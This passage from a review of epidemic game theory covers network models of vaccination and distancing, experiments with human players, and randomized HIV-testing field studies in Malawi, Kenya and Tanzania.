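Uneven degrees can also raise coverage if people copy hubs. In *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012) simulated 5,000 people on a random network, a network based on contact patterns in Vancouver and a highly uneven network. Some players choose a best response, estimating their own risk from the number of neighbours who don't intend to vaccinate. If each such neighbour would infect a player with probability 50%, one creates a risk of 50% and two create a risk of 75%, so at r = 0.7 the player vaccinates if she has at least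 two.

Imitators instead pick one neighbour at random. If that neighbour has made the other choice, they copy it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−5g)),

where g is what they expect to gain by switching. An imitator who would gain 0.2 switches 73% of the time, and one who would lose 0.2 still switches 27% of the time. A best responder tends to do the opposite of her neighbours, because vaccinated neighbours make her safer. An imitator may join them even when it doesn't pay.

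Imitation raised coverage when vaccination was cheap and lowered it when it was expensive. The effect was largest in the most uneven network, where hubs had strong reasons to vaccinate and people with few contacts copied them. This copying gave hubs less reason to vaccinate, which could offset the gain. When imitators responded three times as strongly to differences in payoff, coverage moved close to the best-response level.

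At intermediate costs, imitation made outbreaks larger, sometimes even while raising vaccination coverage, because people who declined the vaccine clustered together. Suppose 80% of a population is vaccinated, everyone has ten contacts, and an infected person transmits to each unvaccinated contact with probability 30%. If unvaccinated people are scattered evenly, an infected person has about two unvaccinated contacts and infects 0.6 people on average, so the outbreak dies out. If half of an infected person's contacts are unvaccinated, that person infects 1.5 people on average and the outbreak grows. Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues averaged 100 outbreaks in each of 100 simulations, so this finding has much better statistical support than Lagos and colleagues' comparison of four network shapes.

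Imitators can also make a worse choice by copying a neighbour who was merely lucky. In *Positive and negative effects of social impact on evolutionary vaccination game* (Ichinose and Kurisaku, 2016), players compare their actual outcome in the last flu season with a neighbour's. Infection lowers a player's payoff by 1, while escaping infection without vaccination leaves it unchanged. If vaccination lowers the payoff by 0.3, a vaccinated player who compares herself with an unvaccinated neighbour who escaped infection gives up vaccination 95% of the time. She does so even if the risk of infection without vaccination was 50%, whereas a best responder would keep vaccinating.

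Some of these players ignore payoffs and follow the majority of their neighbours. Their conformity reduced vaccination on a square lattice and on a random network where everyone had four contacts, because fewer than half of the players vaccinated there to begin with. On a scale-free network, it raised coverage when vaccination cost less than about 0.4 and lowered it when the cost was above about 0.5. Ichinose and Kurisaku also describe earlier work by Cardillo and colleagues in which hubs promoted vaccination with a perfect vaccine. When the vaccine was imperfect, networks with evenly distributed contacts did better than uneven ones.

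When a vaccine is imperfect, coverage can depend on past coverage. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) first studies imitation in a well-mixed population. In one setting, R₀ is 2.5 and the vaccine reduces the rate at which a person catches the infection by 40%. If nobody else vaccinates, the vaccine lowers a person's risk of infection from 89% to 74%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If everybody else does, it lowers the risk from 77% to 58%, or about 18 points. If vaccination costs 17% as much as infection, which lies between these two gains, universal vaccination and no vaccination can therefore both persist. If a rise in cost makes coverage collapse, returning to the old cost is not enough to restore it.

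On a square lattice of 2,500 people, Fu and colleagues found this dependence on history even with a vaccine that was 80% effective and cost about 1.5% as much as infection. They attribute the fragility partly to clusters of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Because the two settings use different vaccines and costs, comparing them doesn't show how much of the fragility comes from the lattice.

### Linking similar places

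Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2020), in *Impact of Network Assortativity on Epidemic and Vaccination Behaviour*, isolate the effect of assortativity by rearranging links without changing any node's degree. They repeatedly choose two links and reconnect the four ends, joining either the two most connected nodes or the most connected and the least connected. Each of the 3,000 nodes is a suburb with a well-mixed population, and links represent daily travel. Parents decide whether to vaccinate newborns against a disease like measles. They copy people they meet, and switch towards vaccination when infection is common and away from vaccination when infection is rare.

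Vaccination and infection rose and fell in waves. The first wave was largest in networks without strong assortativity in either direction. In strongly assortative networks, where well-connected suburbs linked to one another, later waves shrank until infection settled at a steady level. In networks that mostly linked well-connected suburbs to poorly connected ones, later waves began to grow again after about 20 years.

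Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the vaccinating suburbs are. In assortative networks, these suburbs remained in connected clusters even when most suburbs had turned against vaccination, whereas in the other networks they were scattered and more likely to switch. Clustering can thus stabilise vaccination over decades, although it made a single outbreak larger in the simulations of Ndeffo Mbah and colleagues.

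The evidence comes from ten networks per setting. The published equation for vaccination contains an error, because both of its terms are positive or zero as written, so coverage could never fall, but it falls repeatedly in the simulations. Each node is a suburb, so the results provide little information about clusters within a town.

### Keeping degrees and averaging the rest

*Game-Theoretic Protection Adoption Against Networked SIS Epidemics* (Satapathi and Hota, 2024) averages over everything except people's degree, health and use of protection. Any two healthy people with the same degree therefore face the same risk, even if one has only infected contacts. Players know their own health and degree, and the chance Θ that a randomly chosen contact would transmit the infection. Players are myopic, and infected people always use protection because going without it brings a larger penalty.

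If protection multiplies a healthy person's risk by α, infection costs L and protection costs c, a person with d contacts protects herself when

Θ > c/[L(1 − α)d].

The level of infection at which people start protecting themselves falls as their number of contacts, d, rises. A well-mixed model has a single threshold for everyone. Satapathi and Hota prove that the model has at most one equilibrium in which infection persists, and none when transmission is too weak.

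In one of their examples, a quarter of the population has each degree from 1 to 4, L is 20 and protection halves the risk. At a price of 10, people with 3 or 4 contacts protect themselves and the others don't. As the price rises, protection disappears first among the least connected:

| Number of contacts | Price at which nobody buys protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 19.4 |

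This ordering relies on adding up the risks from separate contacts, and it can fail for people with very many contacts, as in the earlier mask example.

Satapathi and Hota also compare three populations, each with an average of 10.5 contacts per person, and find less infection where the number of contacts varies more from person to person. This pattern could arise without strategic behaviour, because people with few contacts escape infection more often whatever anyone chooses. If no healthy person used protection, with a transmission rate of 0.6 per contact and a recovery rate of 0.4, their equations would give a prevalence of 94% if everyone had 10.5 contacts, but 81% if a quarter of people had 1 contact, a quarter had 2, a quarter had 19 and a quarter had 20.

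### Players who look ahead on a network

The players in *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks* foresee the whole course of an SIR epidemic. Each knows her own degree and chooses how much to reduce her contact at each moment. Players who are infected but have no symptoms behave as if they were susceptible. The model treats people with the same degree and health as identical, but it also tracks how often a susceptible person of one degree has an infected neighbour of another degree. It therefore includes the correlation between the health of two linked people, but not correlations within larger groups, such as three mutual friends.

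This correlation matters most when people have few contacts. The paper first considers networks where everyone has k contacts, and sets the transmission rate per contact at 4/k and the recovery rate at 1. In a well-mixed population with the same overall transmission, an early case would infect 4 others on average. With k = 4, someone who has just caught the infection has three contacts left to infect. She infects each with probability 50%, so she infects 1.5 on average. With k = 20, she infects about 3.2. If nobody changed their behaviour, about 85% of people would become infected when k = 4, compared with 98% in the well-mixed population.

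Players make their greatest effort slightly after the epidemic peaks. At the start, staying safe would require a long period of isolation, which can be worse for them than infection. Later, when less of the epidemic remains, a shorter effort may be enough to avoid infection altogether.

How effort changes with k depends on the social cost of reducing contact. If this cost is the same for everyone, effort increases with k because the epidemic is more severe. If it is proportional to k, effort is strongest at around six contacts. It is weaker with fewer contacts because the epidemic is milder, and weaker with more because the social cost is too high. This second pattern partly reflects the choice of 4/k as the transmission rate. At a given level of infection, a person with 20 contacts then faces about the same total exposure as a person with 4, but her social cost of distancing is five times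 as high. If 10% of contacts are infectious and avoiding infection is worth 50, the person with 20 contacts keeps all her contact and the person with 4 reduces hers to 45%.

The paper then constructs a more realistic network, with degrees from 2 to 100 that are consistent with contact surveys. The network is artificial because the surveys give the numbers of contacts but not the links. It is assortative, and the calculations divide people into five groups that average about 3, 5, 8, 13 and 31 contacts. The best-connected group, only 7% of the population, becomes infected first. The remaining susceptible people have fewer contacts on average, so the epidemic slows sooner than it would in a population with equal degrees. This benefits people with few contacts, though assortativity reduces the benefit. A well-mixed model can't produce this difference between groups.

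The paper tests its averaging against ten simulated epidemics on networks of 15,000 people and finds close agreement. The method assumes that short loops are rare, and these networks contain few of them. The test therefore supports the averaging for large networks with mostly random links, but not for households or circles of friends.

### A disease with an incubation period

*Learning Contact Policies for SEIR Epidemics on Networks* (Wang, 2026) adds an exposed stage, in which people have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. Players know their own stage, their degree and the future course of the epidemic. Exposed players know they can no longer avoid infection, so they return to normal contact unless the model gives them a reason to care about infecting others.

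Unlike the previous model, this one ignores correlations between the health of linked people. It keeps only how often people of one degree link to people of another. A susceptible person's best level of contact, as a fraction of normal, is

√[k^(ε−1)/(βΘV)]

whenever this lies between the minimum and 1. Here Θ is the chance that a contact is infectious, β is the transmission rate, and V is what avoiding infection is worth. The social cost of distancing is proportional to k^ε. If ε is 0, the cost doesn't depend on degree, and when a person with 2 contacts keeps 90% of normal contact, a person with 20 keeps only 28%. If ε is 1, both keep the same fraction. This is a gradual version of the earlier contrast between a flat price and a price per meeting. Players don't choose all or nothing because each further reduction in contact costs more than the last.

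Although the equations allow degrees to vary, Wang's simulations give everyone the same degree, k. The equations then become those of a well-mixed population, and k affects the results only through the cost of distancing. The simulations therefore show the effect of incubation but not of network structure.

With an incubation period half as long as the infectious period, infections peaked later and people took weaker precautions. For k = 4, the peak came after 4.5 average infectious periods instead of 2.1, and the share of people who became infected rose from 92.5% to 94.7%. For k = 12, that share rose from 97.9% to 98.1%. Wang proves that infection grows more slowly at first if contact is fixed, but the finding about weaker precautions comes from simulations.

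For k = 20, Wang reports that people reduced contact to the minimum of 10% for most of the epidemic. That can't be right, because each case would then infect only 0.4 others, yet 98% of people became infected, which is the total to expect if people hardly changed their behaviour.

### Same degrees, different links

Networks with the same degree distribution can have different equilibria. Twelve people with two contacts each can form one ring or four separate triangles. Suppose they play the inoculation game and protection costs 30% as much as infection. In the triangles, nobody chooses protection, because a person's risk is at most 3/12, or 25%. In the ring, at least three people choose protection in every equilibrium, because no unprotected stretch can contain more than three people. A model based only on degrees would make the same prediction for both networks.

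Ichinose and Kurisaku similarly simulated a square lattice and a random network, with four contacts per person on both. Without vaccination, the infection needed a 24% higher transmission rate on the lattice to reach 90% of people. Even after the transmission rates were adjusted for this difference, fewer people vaccinated on the lattice than on the random network when they copied neighbours with better outcomes.

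The degree distribution is enough to predict who gives up protection first as its cost rises, if links are otherwise random and people know their own degree but respond to an average contact. It is also enough to show why a flat cost makes hubs more careful than others, while a cost per contact may not. Predicting how much the early infection of hubs protects everyone else also requires knowing how people of different degrees link to one another.

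An explicit graph is necessary when the prediction depends on particular neighbours or groups. Examples are an outbreak among clustered vaccine refusers, a second wave in a group that the first one missed, and the low infection on the small-world network in the simulations of Lagos and colleagues. A graph is also necessary when players can see that a particular friend is ill, because two people with ten contacts each may then have very different reasons to stay at home.

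## Experiments with human players

Simulated players follow the rule the modeller gives them, such as copying a neighbour or maximising the day's payoff. In an experiment with people, researchers set the payoffs and control what participants can see to find out which rule, if any, describes the participants' choices.

### Cutting ties to people who are visibly infected

Nunner, Buskens and colleagues (2023), in *Disease avoidance threatens social cohesion in a large-scale social networking experiment*, placed 2,879 online participants in contact networks of 60. Everyone could see the whole network and who was susceptible, infected or recovered. In each round, participants could end ties with some of their contacts and propose new ties, which formed only if the other person agreed. A susceptible person had a 15% chance per round of catching the disease from each infected contact. Infection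 lasted four rounds and left people immune. A game ended after 20 rounds or when nobody was infected, and each participant played two games.

Participants earned 100 points per round for having exactly six ties, and less for having more or fewer. They could earn up to 20 more depending on clustering, meaning how many of their contacts were also linked to one another. This bonus was highest with no such links in one of the two games, and with many in the other. They lost 14 points for each round they were infected.

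When healthy participants could end a tie, they did so 69% of the time if the other person was infected and 9% of the time if that person was susceptible. Other things being equal, the odds that they wanted a tie with a susceptible person were about 60% lower if that person had an infected neighbour. Infected and immune participants also avoided infected people, although they had nothing to lose from the contact. In Lagos and colleagues' game with visible infection, infected and immune players accept every meeting.

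Infected participants had 2.8 ties on average, down from 7.4 just before they became infected. In the simulations that Nunner and colleagues ran beforehand, infected players kept 5.6 ties. The disease rarely reached more than six of the 60 people, too few to test whether epidemics are smaller in clustered networks.

Keeping safe in this way left participants in worse network positions. They started with the ideal amount of clustering, but it rose in the games that rewarded low clustering and fell in the games that rewarded high clustering. Random choices had the same effect in simulations, so participants probably ignored clustering. Clustering was harder to track than infection because infected people appeared in red, while participants had to work out for themselves which of their contacts were linked.

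Nunner and colleagues consider the avoidance strong for such a low penalty. But they compare it with simulated players who are myopic, and a player who looks ahead has much more reason to avoid infection. Under the scoring formula, a player who goes from six ties to five loses 2.6 points per round. A tie to an infected person adds a 15% risk of losing 14 points in the next round, an expected loss of 2.1 points, so a myopic player with six ties would keep it. Over four rounds, though, an infected player loses 56 points. For a player who looks ahead, one round of contact therefore means an expected loss of 8.4 points, so ending the tie is worthwhile unless she expects to catch the infection later anyway.

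The avoidance also made infected participants lose more points. Someone with three ties earned about 25 points less per round than someone with six, a larger loss than the official penalty. The more others shunned the infected, the more reason a participant had to stay healthy, so part of what looks like excessive caution may have been a sensible response to this shunning.

### A virtual disease with a published infection rate

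Participants had much less information in the online game described in *Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* (Chen, Griffith and colleagues, 2013). They knew their own health and the prevalence in the previous round, but not who else was infected. The game had no contact network. The disease followed an SIS process for 45 rounds, and each infection lasted four rounds.

In every round, healthy participants chose between a safe action, which ruled out infection in the next round, and a risky one, which led to infection with a probability of 0.8 times the prevalence. They earned 60 cents in gift-card credit for the risky action. Choosing the safe action reduced this by 35 cents in one condition and 45 cents in the other, with 53 participants in each. Infected participants earned 10 cents per round and made no choice.

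From round 10 onwards, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the safe action when it was cheaper, although the difference was smaller and not statistically significant in one of the four analyses. A rise of 10 percentage points in prevalence made them 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to choose the safe action in round 10, and 22 to 23 percentage points more likely by the end of the game. When prevalence stayed at 20%, they became 6 to 10 percentage points less likely to choose it every ten rounds, which Chen and colleagues compare to the fatigue that leads people to stop using condoms.

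Past infections also affected participants' choices. Someone who had caught the disease in half of her risky rounds was about 12.5 percentage points more likely to protect herself than someone who had caught it in a quarter of them. A player who maximises her expected earnings should ignore past infections, because participants knew the formula and the latest prevalence, and earlier bad luck added no information about the current risk. She should also choose the safe action whenever prevalence is above some threshold, but most participants did not follow this rule.

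The disease persisted in both conditions. If every healthy participant had chosen the safe action for four rounds in a row, the disease would have disappeared. This would have cost each of them at most $1.40 or $1.80, depending on the condition, and everyone could then have earned 60 cents in every remaining round. Chen and colleagues note that the persistence fits the theoretical prediction that selfish players do not eradicate a disease by themselves.

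The amount of protection fits much less well. Infection lowers earnings by up to 50 cents in each of four rounds, or $2 in total. At a prevalence of 40%, the risky action leads to infection 32% of the time. Protection saves less than the 64 cents this implies, because a participant who stays healthy has to pay again in the next round or take the same risk. If prevalence stays at 40%, someone who always chooses the safe action earns 25 cents per round in the cheaper condition and 15 cents in the other, while someone who never chooses it earns an average of 32 cents.

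If nobody used protection, prevalence would settle at about 69%. Even then, never using protection would earn a player 26 cents per round, slightly more than always using it in the cheaper condition. At a steady prevalence, purely selfish players who looked ahead would therefore hardly ever protect themselves in either condition, except perhaps near the end of the game. Yet many participants protected themselves, and prevalence was well below the level it would have reached without protection. They may have cared about infecting others, or overlooked that avoiding infection in one round often just postpones it.

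Two features of the design limit these comparisons. The computer chose the risky action for anyone who did not respond in time, and about a third of participants chose for themselves in less than a fifth of the rounds in which they were healthy. Each condition also had only one epidemic, so any chance event during it affected everyone in that condition.

### Free riding on other people's vaccines

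*Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (Ibuka, Li and colleagues, 2014) studied 269 students in groups of eight to ten. The students played 24 rounds, each representing a separate flu season, and everyone in a group decided at the same time whether to get vaccinated. The vaccine cost 20 or 60 points. Infection cost 100 points for "young" players and 150 or 400 for "elderly" ones. Vaccination halved both the risk of infection and the loss from it. Two points were worth one cent.

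Participants saw a table that gave their risk of infection for each level of vaccination in the group. In the low-risk condition, an unvaccinated player's risk was 80% if nobody got vaccinated, 10% if a fifth of the group did and zero if half did. In the high-risk condition, the risk was still 70% when 60% of the group had been vaccinated, but fell to 10% when 70% had been. After each round, participants learned how many others had been vaccinated and how many had become infected.

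As theory predicts, people were less likely to get vaccinated when more of the other players had done so in the previous round. As the share of others vaccinated rose from 0% to 100%, the predicted probability of vaccination fell from 83% to 57% in the high-risk condition and from 42% to 29% in the low-risk condition. Ibuka and colleagues define free riding as this response and do not compare it with a computed equilibrium.

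Their risk table makes such a test possible. In the high-risk condition, if six others in a group of ten get vaccinated, a young player expects to lose 70 points without the vaccine. If she gets it, coverage reaches 70% and she has a 5% risk of losing 50 points to infection, so she expects to lose only 2.5 points plus the price of the vaccine. She would therefore buy it at either price. If seven others get vaccinated, the vaccine saves her only 8.5 points, so she would not buy it at either price.

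The same calculation for every type of player gives these results for groups of ten:

| Condition | Coverage in a pure equilibrium | Average coverage observed |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | usually 70% | 67% |
| Low risk | 20% to 30% | 40% |

Average coverage was thus close to equilibrium when the risk was high and above it when the risk was low. Individual responses were much weaker than the theory implies. A selfish player who knew how many others would get vaccinated would accept the vaccine below a certain level of coverage and refuse it above that level. As coverage rose, however, the estimated probability of accepting fell by only 26 percentage points in the high-risk condition and 13 in the low-risk one. Part of the gap arises because participants had to guess current coverage from the previous round, which was a poor guide since the costs and risks changed every three rounds.

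Each earlier infection made participants about 7 percentage points more likely to vaccinate, although the rounds were independent and past infections provided no new information about the risk. Participants in Chen and colleagues' game also reacted to such uninformative bad luck.

### Knowing one's number of contacts but not the network

Charness, Feri and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, tested what people do when they are unsure who is linked to whom. The experiment did not involve infection, but in one game participants could free ride on a contact's payment, much as people can free ride on a contact's precautions. Each of five participants in a network chose whether to pay 50 points. A participant received 100 points if she or at least one of her contacts paid, and nothing otherwise.

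In some sessions, participants saw the network and their position in it. In others, they knew only their number of contacts and the probability that the computer had drawn the most connected of three possible networks. They played 40 periods for money, in a new position each period.

When participants knew the network, 88% of their choices matched one particular equilibrium, in which three people paid for protection. Another equilibrium required only two people to pay and gave the group 400 points instead of 350, but participants did not settle on it. The two best-connected people would have had to pay, and they did better by leaving it to the others.

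Limiting players' information left only one equilibrium, and participants followed it closely. When the most connected network was 80% likely, 84% of choices matched the equilibrium, in which people with one or two contacts pay and people with three do not. When that network was 20% likely, only people with one contact pay in equilibrium, and 88% of choices matched. These results support the theory of Galeotti and colleagues, in which a player's decision depends on how many contacts she has and what she believes about the network.

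However, these experiments don't test whether well-connected people protect themselves from infection. In this game a contact can only help, so the people with the fewest contacts pay. In an epidemic a contact can also infect, so the model of Leduc and Momot usually predicts that the people with the most contacts protect themselves.

Uncertainty did more harm when choices were strategic complements. In a second game, participants could take a safe 50 points or become active and earn 33.3 points for each active contact. Three people who were all linked to one another could earn 66.7 each by becoming active together. When participants knew that the network contained such a group, its members became active 74% of the time. When they knew only that such a group was 80% likely, people with two contacts were active 31% of the time and people with three 51%, and activity declined over the session.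 Activity declined even when the probability was 95%, although the active outcome was still an equilibrium. This suggests that protective measures that need a critical mass could be hard to establish among people who don't know how their contacts are connected.

### Networks with hidden infection

The experiment in *Social distancing in networks* (Gallo, Barak and Langtry, 2023) combined an explicit contact network with hidden infection. It ran online during the first wave of COVID-19, with a nearly representative sample of the US population. Participants chose whether to practise social distancing before the computer selected the first case, so nobody could know who would be infected. The network was either a star or a complete network.

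Barak, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase*, used the same kind of game with groups of five in China. Distancing cost 35 points. The first case was drawn at random and had a 50% chance of becoming infected if distancing, or a 100% chance if not. Infection then had a 65% chance of crossing each link between people who were not distancing. Those who distanced could neither catch the infection from others nor pass it on.

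Suppose that players are selfish and lose 100 points if infected. In a star where nobody distances, the centre has a 72% risk of infection. Distancing lowers it to 10%, which saves her 62 points on average, more than the cost of distancing. Once the centre distances, a leaf can be infected only as the first case, so distancing would save her just 10 points, less than the cost. In the only pure equilibrium, the centre distances alone. In a complete network of five people, three distance in equilibrium. With two people not distancing, each would save 23 points by distancing, which is less than the cost, but with three not distancing, each would save 42, which is more.

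Gallo and colleagues found that players distanced more than they would in equilibrium. Players also distanced more when they knew that their position made them a potential superspreader. In the star network, self-interest would have this effect because the centre is most at risk, but so would concern for others, so the finding does not distinguish between the two motives. Fines increased distancing, while messages encouraging it had a smaller and less reliable effect.

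In the game run by Nunner and colleagues, participants could avoid infected people one by one. Comparing that game with these can't show how much the visibility of infections affects behavior, because the games also differ in network size, payoffs, length and whether people could form new ties. Measuring that effect would require a single game in which researchers randomly assign groups to see infections or not.

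Some designs lie between the two extremes. *Spontaneous social distancing in response to a simulated epidemic* (Kleczkowski, Maharaj and colleagues, 2015) reports a virtual experiment in which each player controls one person on a square lattice. A diagram of the game shows that the player can see who is infected only within a radius of four steps, which covers 48 people. She then chooses a contact radius. If she chooses 1.5, she meets her eight nearest neighbours, whether they are infected or not. She therefore knows which contacts are dangerous but cannot avoid them individually, much like the players of Eksin and colleagues, who choose one activity level for all their contacts.

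A planned trial would compare the effects of local and global information on voluntary quarantine. The protocol, *Effect of local versus global risk and normative information on voluntary quarantine*, describes a phone app that spreads a "digital pathogen" between participants over Bluetooth. Participants would decide whether to quarantine while going about their normal lives, so the pathogen would spread through a real contact network.

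### Does limited rationality fit better?

A Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone always makes the best choice, however little it matters. In a logit model, people choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If protection pays D points less than going without it, a person protects herself with probability

1/(1 + e^(σD)),

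where σ measures rationality. At σ = 0 she chooses at random, and as σ grows her choice approaches the best response.

The following table shows how much a participant in the game of Charness and colleagues would lose on average by departing from the equilibrium if everyone else followed it. It covers the version with free riding in which the most connected network had a probability of 80%.

| Number of contacts | Equilibrium choice | Average loss from the other choice | Share making the equilibrium choice |
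|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay | 36 points | 93% |
| 2 | pay | 17 points | 60% |
| 3 | don't pay | 50 points | 90% |

People with two contacts departed from equilibrium at least four times as often as the others, and Charness and colleagues suggest this is because they had the least to lose. Nash equilibrium predicts the most common choice in each row, while logit choice also explains where most of the mistakes occur. But logit choice doesn't explain why people with three contacts, who had more to lose than people with one, made slightly more mistakes.

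Logit choice also fits the vaccination experiment. In this model, random mistakes move coverage towards 50%, and observed coverage was closer to 50% than the equilibrium was in both conditions. The excess vaccination in the low-risk condition could therefore be due to random mistakes rather than concern for others.

Mistakes can even stop an epidemic. Maitra, Paarporn and Eksin (2026), in *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning*, prove that the disease-free state can be stable when players are not very rational, but is unstable when they are highly rational or imitate successful players. In their model, fully rational players stop taking precautions when infection disappears, so it can return, while less rational players sometimes continue by mistake. If R₀ is 1.5 and precautions stop transmission completely, infection dies out as long as at least a third of people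 take them. But players who choose at random protect themselves only half the time, which is not enough if R₀ is above 2. R₀ was 3.2 in the game of Chen and colleagues, so random mistakes alone could not have ended the outbreak.

Neither theory explains why past infections affected behaviour in two experiments where they carried no information. That pattern fits players who learn from their own results, like the farmers simulated by Enright and Kao. Players exaggerating the risk would not be enough to explain the networking experiment either. Nunner and colleagues raised the perceived severity and infectiousness of the disease in their simulations to match the participants' caution, but the simulated infected players were still less isolated than those in the experiment.

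In computer security experiments described in *Morshed* (2020) and *BASCPS* (2020), 145 students each defended a network alone, dividing 24 units of defence among its links. They played ten rounds per network and could earn $7.50 for a successful defence in a randomly chosen round. On average, they moved more defence to the critical link as they gained experience. Because each student made all the decisions for a network, any misallocation reflected a misjudgement of the risk and not an attempt to free ride on someone else's protection, but the task cannot show how people respond when an unprotected neighbour endangers them.

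### Small stakes, strangers and short games

In the games of Chen and colleagues and of Ibuka and colleagues, an infection cost a player at most $2. In the networking experiment, the 56-point penalty was worth 11 pence, and many participants lost less than that because they received a bonus only if their points were worth more than their guaranteed pay of £5 an hour. Someone well below that level lost no money by becoming infected. Experiments with such small stakes can show whether people respond to a change in price or risk, but not how much income or company they would give up to avoid a serious illness.

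Real illness may influence behaviour in these games. Nunner and colleagues ran their sessions in July 2021 and suggest that the pandemic may have made participants more cautious, even though the instructions never mentioned it. The experiment in China provides more direct evidence. Half a year after the Hubei lockdown, Barak and colleagues recruited participants from 11 provinces and found that distancing in the game depended on where people lived and how strict their lockdown had been. Participants were therefore responding to more than the game's points, and the same experiment might give different results in a population that had not just lived through an epidemic.

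The contacts were artificial too. A participant who cut a tie lost a few points and could replace the contact with another stranger, whereas a parent can't replace an infected child. Nunner and colleagues propose making some ties permanent in future experiments, which would also let the disease spread further. They suggest delaying when an infection becomes visible, so that participants can pass it on before anyone knows they have it.

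Finally, these games last about an hour, so participants never experience the months of loneliness or lost income that could weaken their willingness to keep their distance. Chen and colleagues found that protection declined within 45 rounds when prevalence was low, but clicking a button in a round is very different from spending a week at home.

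## Field evidence on risk, contacts and hidden infection

Players in laboratory games risk a few dollars, while people who have sex without a condom where HIV is common risk a fatal disease. The virus can go unnoticed for years, so they often cannot tell whether they or their partners have it. HIV tests therefore let researchers observe what people do when a hidden infection becomes known. Comparing tested and untested people would be misleading, because those who seek a test may already be more careful or more worried than others. The most informative studies therefore leave it to chance who learns their status.

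### Learning one's own status

In the earlier models, either result can push behaviour in either direction, depending on how much people care about infecting others.

Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, used a lottery in rural Malawi to vary the reward for collecting HIV test results. Nurses tested 2,812 people at home, and 6.3% had HIV. Participants then drew vouchers worth between nothing and three dollars, redeemable only if they collected their results at a temporary centre. Each centre's location was also random. Only 34% of people without a voucher collected their results, and a voucher of any value raised that share by about 43 percentage points.

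A voucher lottery makes it possible to estimate the effect of knowing one's result. Suppose that people with vouchers later bought 0.43 more condoms on average than people without. If vouchers affected purchases only by getting people to learn their results, people who learned because of a voucher must have bought one more condom each, on average. Thornton calculates the effect this way, using the voucher amounts and the distances to the centres. Two months after the results became available, interviewers gave participants 30 cents and offered to sell them cheap condoms. Participants could spend only those 30 cents, so voucher money could not affect what they bought.

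Among 956 sexually active people without HIV, learning their HIV test result had no significant effect on condom purchases. Among 52 sexually active people with HIV, it raised purchases by about 1.4 condoms, though this estimate fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Sexually active people in one district reported having sex about five times a month, so 1.4 condoms would last them just over a week.

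Learning of a negative result did change people's beliefs. At the follow-up, about half of the HIV-negative people who had not collected their results thought they might be infected, compared with 13% of those who had. Positive results were less convincing, or harder to admit to an interviewer, since half of the people who had learned they were infected still reported no likelihood of being infected.

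If people respond to information, a test result should matter most when it contradicts what they believed. Thornton estimated that a positive result raised the chance of buying condoms by 54 percentage points among people who had thought they were uninfected and by 11 points among the rest. Both estimates are very imprecise. The difference between them was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

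Gong (2015), in *HIV Testing and Risky Sexual Behaviour*, found much clearer effects of surprise in a trial in Kenya and Tanzania. The trial randomly assigned volunteers to have an HIV test at the start or six months later. Gong measured risky sex by counting new cases of gonorrhoea and chlamydia rather than relying on self-reports. An unexpected positive HIV result raised the chance of catching either infection by 10.5 percentage points, and an unexpected negative result lowered it by 5 points. Expected results had no significant effect. Gong concludes that self-interest outweighed concern for others, because people who learned they had HIV no longer had a reason to protect themselves from it.

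McDermott (2014), in *Information and the Spread of HIV*, analysed the same trial and also reported what people said about their behaviour. Both studies measured prior beliefs with four questions about how likely people thought they were to have or get the AIDS virus and how much this worried them. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for people tested at the start and the second is for people tested later.

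| HIV status | Belief before the test | New gonorrhoea or chlamydia | Reported any unprotected sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | infection unlikely | 9%, 1% | 38%, 60% |
| Infected | infection likely | 8%, 13% | 36%, 56% |
| Uninfected | infection likely | 2%, 6% | 57%, 59% |
| Uninfected | infection unlikely | 2%, 2% | 54%, 58% |

The top row covers surprising bad news. Each group had 94 people, so the difference between 9% and 1% is about eight people against one. Those who received the news reported less unprotected sex than the untested group, although more of them caught a new infection.

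Gong's explanation is that the participants hid their behaviour from interviewers. McDermott proposes that they told the truth but chose different partners. Choosing riskier partners can raise the risk of infection as much as having more of them. Suppose an infected partner transmits chlamydia with probability 50%. Someone with one partner from a group in which 2% have chlamydia then has a 1% risk of catching it. The risk rises to about 9% with nine such partners, or with one partner from a group in which 18% are infected.

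The two explanations have opposite implications for testing. If people who learn they have HIV take more risks with uninfected partners, testing spreads the virus. If they seek out partners who probably have it too, they catch more of the other infections common in that group, but endanger fewer uninfected people. In most field studies, the tendency of similar people to form ties makes it hard to measure how people respond to risk, but here choosing similar partners may itself be the response. The trial did not record the HIV status of every new partner, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

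The second row gives some reason to doubt the self-reports. The people in it had already thought they were likely to be infected, yet a positive result lowered their reported unprotected sex by about as much as it did for people who were surprised. Counselling would produce this pattern if it made everyone with HIV less willing to admit to unprotected sex. But "likely" covered anyone who gave even moderately worried answers, so many of them may still have learned something from a positive result.

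A third experiment points in the same direction as Gong's. Baird, Gong and colleagues studied young women in southern Malawi in *The Heterogeneous Effects of HIV Testing* (2014). In 2009, counsellors offered the women HIV tests at home in 52 of 88 areas, chosen at random, and 98% accepted. About ten months later, counsellors tested women in all 88 areas for HIV and genital herpes. Early testing had no significant effect on either infection overall or on herpes among women without HIV. Among 73 women with HIV, however, herpes was 23 percentage points more common in the areas with early testing than in the others, where 26% had it. The difference was larger among women whose positive result had surprised them.

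That estimate has two weaknesses. First, nobody knew which women in the later-tested areas already had HIV in 2009, and about eight of the 40 who had it in 2010 had probably caught it in between. Baird and colleagues recalculated the effect under the most extreme assumptions about those eight, and it stayed between 22 and 33 percentage points. The second weakness is harder to remove because herpes is lifelong, so the 2010 figures include cases from before the first test. Random assignment makes earlier cases equally common in both groups on average, but with only 73 women, chance could have put more of those cases in one group.

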